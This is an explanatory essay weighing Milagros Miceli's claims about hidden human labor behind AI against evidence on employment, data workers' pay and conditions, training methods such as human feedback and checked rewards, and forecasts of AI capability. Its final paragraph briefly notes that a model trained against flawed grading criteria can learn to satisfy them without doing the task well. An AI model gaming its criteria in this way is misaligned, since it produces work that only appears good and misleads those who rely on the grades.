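Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. Some of the evidence supports an AI effect. The employment declines occur mainly where people use AI to do tasks in a worker's place, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist workers. The gap also persists when the researchers leave out technology firms or account for rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they control for education, it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records, and some of it began before generative AI.

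The records are also limited for Miceli's purposes because they cover only the United States, so a job that software has taken over looks the same in them as a job that has moved to Manila. Relocation should mostly affect jobs that people can do remotely. The gap persists after the researchers allow for remote work, so relocation is unlikely to explain all of it, though it may explain some. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found some evidence that recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 was linked to the availability of remote work in their occupations.

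Their main result was more reassuring. Government household survey data showed no spike in recent graduates' unemployment that summer, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young workers without degrees. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed. It conflicts less with the payroll gap than it seems to, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and takes one in a restaurant counts as employed.

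Research on whole economies mostly finds little change in employment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on overall employment. It also describes losses in particular kinds of work. Four months after ChatGPT came out, writing jobs on one online labor platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Johnston and Makridis found that employment and total wages rose on average in more exposed sectors but fell where AI substituted for workers more directly.

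Casilli is therefore right, so far, that mass unemployment hasn't arrived, but that doesn't show that AI isn't replacing workers. The declines in call centers and in young people's hiring are what early replacement would look like, though nobody yet knows how much of them AI caused.

### Who does the remaining work, and on what terms

Many data workers believe they are training AI to replace people. For the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), researchers from the union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Fifty-two percent of survey respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace their own.

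These answers are beliefs, from a small survey by organizations that campaign on the issue. Data workers often don't know what a client will do with their labels, and a client who wants to automate a job may fail. But the answers make it hard to treat hidden labor as evidence that AI doesn't replace workers. The training-time labor that Miceli documents can make replacement possible. For example, someone who scores a chatbot's replies to customers may be helping a company employ fewer call center agents.

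Miceli could accept all of this and keep the most important part of her argument, because her claim about who does the remaining work, and on what terms, doesn't depend on how much remains. In the invented shop, for both the 23 hours and the 2 hours, the reviewers earn $2 an hour and no customer knows they exist. A fall in total labor reduces the number of reviewers but doesn't improve how they are treated.

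The American survey supports Miceli's account of pay and working conditions, but it gives less support to her account of where the work is done. The workers earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of them relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for that time. The union concludes that bad conditions aren't limited to work that companies send abroad.

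Revelio Labs also tracked where call center workers in middle-income countries went when they changed jobs. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved to technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. This is good evidence that people who leave call centers often end up worse off, but we can learn little from it about data work, where Miceli expects to find the new jobs.

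Some of the remaining work is not "less interesting and more precarious," however. In the payroll study, experienced workers did well in occupations where AI mainly assists people, and freelance machine-learning programmers have hardly lost out. Miceli also warned in the National Geographic interview that relying on tools like ChatGPT makes people less capable, and that a less skilled workforce will earn less. There is little sign of this yet among American employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted the number of workers rather than their base pay, which also doesn't support Taylor's argument that the threat of automation holds wages down. But payroll records exclude most of the people Miceli studies, who work freelance or for outsourcing firms abroad, so her prediction could be right about them even if it is wrong about American office workers.

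Better terms for those annotators would not bring back the jobs that automation removed. If the invented shop followed Williams and Miceli's principle that location shouldn't affect pay, it would give its reviewers the cashiers' $15 an hour. At 70 percent review, it would still spend $650 a day less on wages than it did before automation, though it would also have to pay for the cameras and software. It could probably afford to treat the reviewers fairly.

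## What does the claim imply for forecasts of AI capability?

Miceli has said little about how capable AI will become. Her fullest statement is in the 2022 Noema essay she wrote with Williams and colleagues, which came out weeks before ChatGPT. They called superintelligent machines with their own agency "far from reality" and argued that talk of them distracts the public from the harm AI companies already do, above all to their workers. In her April 2024 interview with the Weizenbaum Institute, Miceli rejected predictions that data workers will become unnecessary. She also said she took no hope from the "fake crocodile tears" of Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who she said lament AI's existential risks and then block every attempt at effective, independent regulation.

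In a December 2025 lecture in Buenos Aires, according to Asia Business Daily, she said that AI "does not create" and only mixes human creations into low-quality results. In these statements, she has not given a date or named a task that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) will be unable to do. "Far from reality" was a fair description of 2022, but nobody can score it as a forecast because it doesn't specify how far.

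No forecaster appears to have answered her directly either. Readers might infer from her work that impressive AI results are secretly produced by humans, that progress will stall without more and more data workers, or that forecasts of powerful AI are sales talk. These inferences are the main connection between her work and forecasts, and they differ greatly in how well the evidence supports them.

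### Hidden people and real results

A demonstration in which people secretly do the work is no evidence of what machines can do. Anyone who judged Google Duplex in 2019 by its successful restaurant bookings would have overrated the software, because people placed some of the calls. Miceli's research gives forecasters good reason to ask who did the work before they count a result as evidence of AI capability.

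Some of the most important recent results pass that test. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on since 1999. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes up to $2^n$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 variables. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes the conjecture as the claim that the worst case takes exponential time. Under the conjecture, better algorithms could reduce the exponent to some fixed fraction of n, but no further. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

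Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. If people had found it instead, the company would have to employ mathematicians who solved a famous problem and agreed to credit a model. The site that published the paper labels the paper's text as mainly AI-generated and rates human understanding of it as "some parts". The result also has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so its correctness doesn't depend on who found it.

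Anthropic has given a more detailed account of the human role in an earlier 2026 result, a new lower bound in number theory. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, gave Claude the problem. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. Sumner asked it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

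These results are also hard to reconcile with Miceli's remark that AI only mixes what people have made. Nobody had written the 3-SAT algorithm down, so Claude can't have copied it. It surely drew on earlier mathematics, as mathematicians do. But if mixing earlier work can refute such an important conjecture, calling AI's output a mixture doesn't imply any limit on what AI can achieve. Miceli was talking about the use of artists' and writers' work without permission, though, and her complaint about consent doesn't depend on the quality of the output.

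### Does progress need ever more human work?

A shortage of human labor would be a better reason to doubt forecasts of rapid progress. Tubaro and colleagues argued in 2020 that AI's need for such labor is permanent. They reasoned that most systems keep needing new data because circumstances change, and that people have to check the output however a system learned, especially as more people use it. They also expected companies to keep using people instead of software wherever people are cheaper. Their argument holds only while AI learns statistically from data and investors keep paying for it, but later versions often drop these conditions. In 2024 Casilli said more strongly that AI systems "cannot train and test themselves". In January 2026 Raymond and colleagues wrote that human work is "increasingly needed".

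Whether this limits progress depends on how much human work each improvement takes, and that has changed as training methods have changed.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, nearly all of which people originally wrote for other purposes. That gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it good at following instructions. Training by human feedback, the method that made ChatGPT possible, adds these steps:

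1. Workers write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of many further requests, and workers judge which are better.
3. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent.
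4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the first model toward answers that score well.

Nobody has to read the answers in the last step. The reward model stands in for the workers, so a limited number of human judgments can guide a much larger amount of training. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. That is impressive evidence of what the contractors' work was worth, and also of how few of them it took. (The 40 don't include the Kenyan workers who labeled violent text, or the millions of people who wrote the original text.)

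Developers then began to replace the human judgments themselves. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model decide which of two answers better followed a short list of written principles, and used its choices to train the reward model. People wrote the principles and still judged which answers were more helpful, but the language model took over judging which were less harmful.

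Models can also write training material, known as synthetic data. *WorkGenesis* (2026), a project that builds simulated workplaces for training agents, used language models to invent the work scenarios, write the files, set the tasks and draft the grading criteria. Models also carried out the tasks, evaluated the results and produced the training examples. A few years earlier, people would have done most of these jobs. The researchers checked the material partly with programs and partly by hand.

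Automatically checked rewards reduce the need for human labor the most. A model attempts a problem, a program tests the answer, for example by running code or verifying a proof in Lean, and the training program reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Without such a test, people would have to rate each attempt, but once an engineer has spent a week writing a problem and its test, the model can attempt it 10,000 times with no further human work. AI systems can therefore largely train and test themselves in mathematics and programming, and Casilli's statement is no longer true as he made it.

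People still have to supply many of the problems. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, points out that the internet provided ready-made text for the first stage of training but nothing comparable exists for this one. Developers must build most tasks from scratch, which takes a lot of labor. They started with mathematics because it is easy to grade, and have since moved into areas such as healthcare and financial modeling. Mechanize, a company that makes programming tasks for AI labs, compares each task to a take-home test for a job applicant, with a prompt, room to work out a complex solution, and a grader or list of criteria for scoring the result.

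### From annotators to specialists

*Sweatshop data is over*, an essay by Mechanize's founders (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), makes the most direct case against the idea that progress depends on low-paid annotators. The founders argue that cheap labeling was enough while models were learning the basics. To teach models to run a large software project, they write, labs now need specialists who work full-time for months on realistic training environments. They call the specialists' knowledge and experience "the bottleneck to further AI progress". Mechanize sells such environments, and the essay ends with a job advertisement, so the founders have an interest in this conclusion.

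Perrigo (2025), in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, examined the argument for TIME and agreed that the big money had moved to expert data. But Meta and TikTok still relied on thousands of contractors to remove harmful content, and low-paid work in Kenya, the Philippines and India was booming. Perrigo quotes Miceli as saying that her group saw "quite the opposite" of a shrinking workforce. She said that much of the current work was algorithmic verification, often done by people who had previously moderated content or labeled data.

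This is the closest Miceli and people who forecast AI come to a debate, though Besiroglu and colleagues don't mention her and the two sides mostly address different questions. Besiroglu and colleagues write about what makes the next model better, while Miceli talks about how many people do data work. Her main evidence, the headcount, is a poor guide to what progress depends on. A growing workforce could be checking chatbots and removing videos for products already in use, while most new capability comes from a much smaller number of engineers and other experts.

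Spending and pay both reflect the move toward specialists. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing The Information, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI laid off at least 500 general annotators that month and announced plans to expand its team of specialists tenfold. The newsletter writer andersonbcdefg, who works in the field, puts specialists' pay at $50 to $200 an hour and says data companies no longer hire low-wage workers in Kenya and the Philippines.

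That last claim goes too far. It contradicts Perrigo's reporting, and in August 2026 Casilli said in Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South* that his group's estimates of the number of data workers had kept rising. Layoffs at one company don't prove the claim either. TransPerfect's cuts in Spain followed the loss of a contract, and another firm may now be doing the same work for Apple. There is good evidence that spending has shifted toward specialists, but nobody has shown that low-paid data work is shrinking worldwide.

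Higher pay may not bring much security. According to andersonbcdefg, once models have a skill, the data that teaches it loses nearly all its value, because models can then produce it cheaply themselves. Labs will then drop the specialists, as they dropped earlier crowdworkers. Julián Posada, Miceli's co-author on the Venezuelan study, argues in an interview that gig-style terms are already spreading to doctors and lawyers (Hendrix 2026, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*).

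Gray and Suri's paradox of the last mile would predict this turnover, but the paradox depends on the software continuing to improve. If human work persists for this reason, its persistence is a by-product of progress, and Miceli could be right about the human labor behind AI even if the most aggressive forecasts of AI capability are also right.

The need for specialists could still slow progress. If experts have to spend months on each environment, AI should improve fastest where a program can check the answer and more slowly where checking takes judgment. Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of a lawyer's work, which no simple scoring script can grade. They expected training on answers a program can check to produce systems that prove theorems, which has happened, but not systems that can handle open-ended work. Forecasts that extrapolate from mathematics to every other job may therefore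 overestimate progress. How long the delay lasts depends partly on how much of the experts' work models can take over, and *WorkGenesis* suggests that models have started to do some of it.

### Interests and accuracy

Miceli's comment about crocodile tears is about sincerity, and the Noema essay's complaint about distraction is about how a story affects the public. Neither is relevant to whether the forecasts are accurate, since Musk and Altman could be insincere about the dangers of AI and still be right about them.

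An executive who is raising money gains from making AI sound powerful, so the executive's prediction is weak evidence by itself. The sensible response is to look for other evidence, and some forecasts are now old enough to check.

In July 2025 Besiroglu and colleagues, who sell training environments, predicted that the training methods of the time would produce AI that could prove theorems and solve hard puzzles. Anthropic published the 3-SAT result 15 months later. Casilli, a critic of the industry who does not sell training environments, had said in 2024 that AI systems could not train and test themselves. That claim has held up less well, so trusting the critic over the sellers on this question would have led to a less accurate forecast.

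Two predictions are too few to establish a track record, and the one about theorems did little to sell Mechanize's product. Its founders' other prediction, that those methods would not be enough for open-ended work, gives labs a reason to buy training environments. It deserves more suspicion for that reason, but the way to test it is to see how well AI systems trained by those methods do such work.

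### Credit for the work, and limits on capability

Miceli has a good reply to much of this, although she hasn't made it in these terms. A system that runs alone may still owe its ability to people. Specialists wrote many of the tasks it practiced on and decided what counted as success, and other people wrote the text it was first trained on. When Claude works on a problem for a day and a half with no help except encouragement, it uses almost no run-time labor, in the report's terms, but still depends on a great deal of training-time labor.

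The Noema essay gives a good example in ImageNet, the largest collection of labeled images when researchers released it in 2009. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had labeled the images for as little as a few cents per task. In 2012 AlexNet, a model trained on ImageNet, beat its rivals at recognizing images by a wide margin and brought deep learning, the approach behind today's AI, into the mainstream. Williams and colleagues are right that the workers made this possible and got very little for it. If pay should reflect the value that work creates, as Williams and Miceli hold, the workers' claim to better pay grows stronger as AI becomes more capable.

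An ability that depends on people's labor isn't necessarily limited to what those people could do. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), by He and colleagues at Microsoft, reported that a model trained on ImageNet's human labels made errors on 4.9 percent of the test images, compared with 5.1 percent for a person who had practiced this narrow test. One reason this is possible is that several workers had voted on each image, which removed many individual mistakes before the model was trained.

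With checked rewards, the gap between a model and the people who train it can be much wider, because recognizing a good answer is often easier than finding one. In the logic problem 3-SAT, for example, anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the conditions one at a time, even if finding it would have taken them longer than a lifetime. The person who writes the check doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, and a model trained against the check can become better at solving it than anyone who helped to build the model. A lawyer who writes grading criteria for legal arguments has less of this advantage, since a model can learn to satisfy flawed criteria without arguing well. The quality of specialists' work matters more in such cases, which gives labs that want capable systems a practical reason to pay for it.
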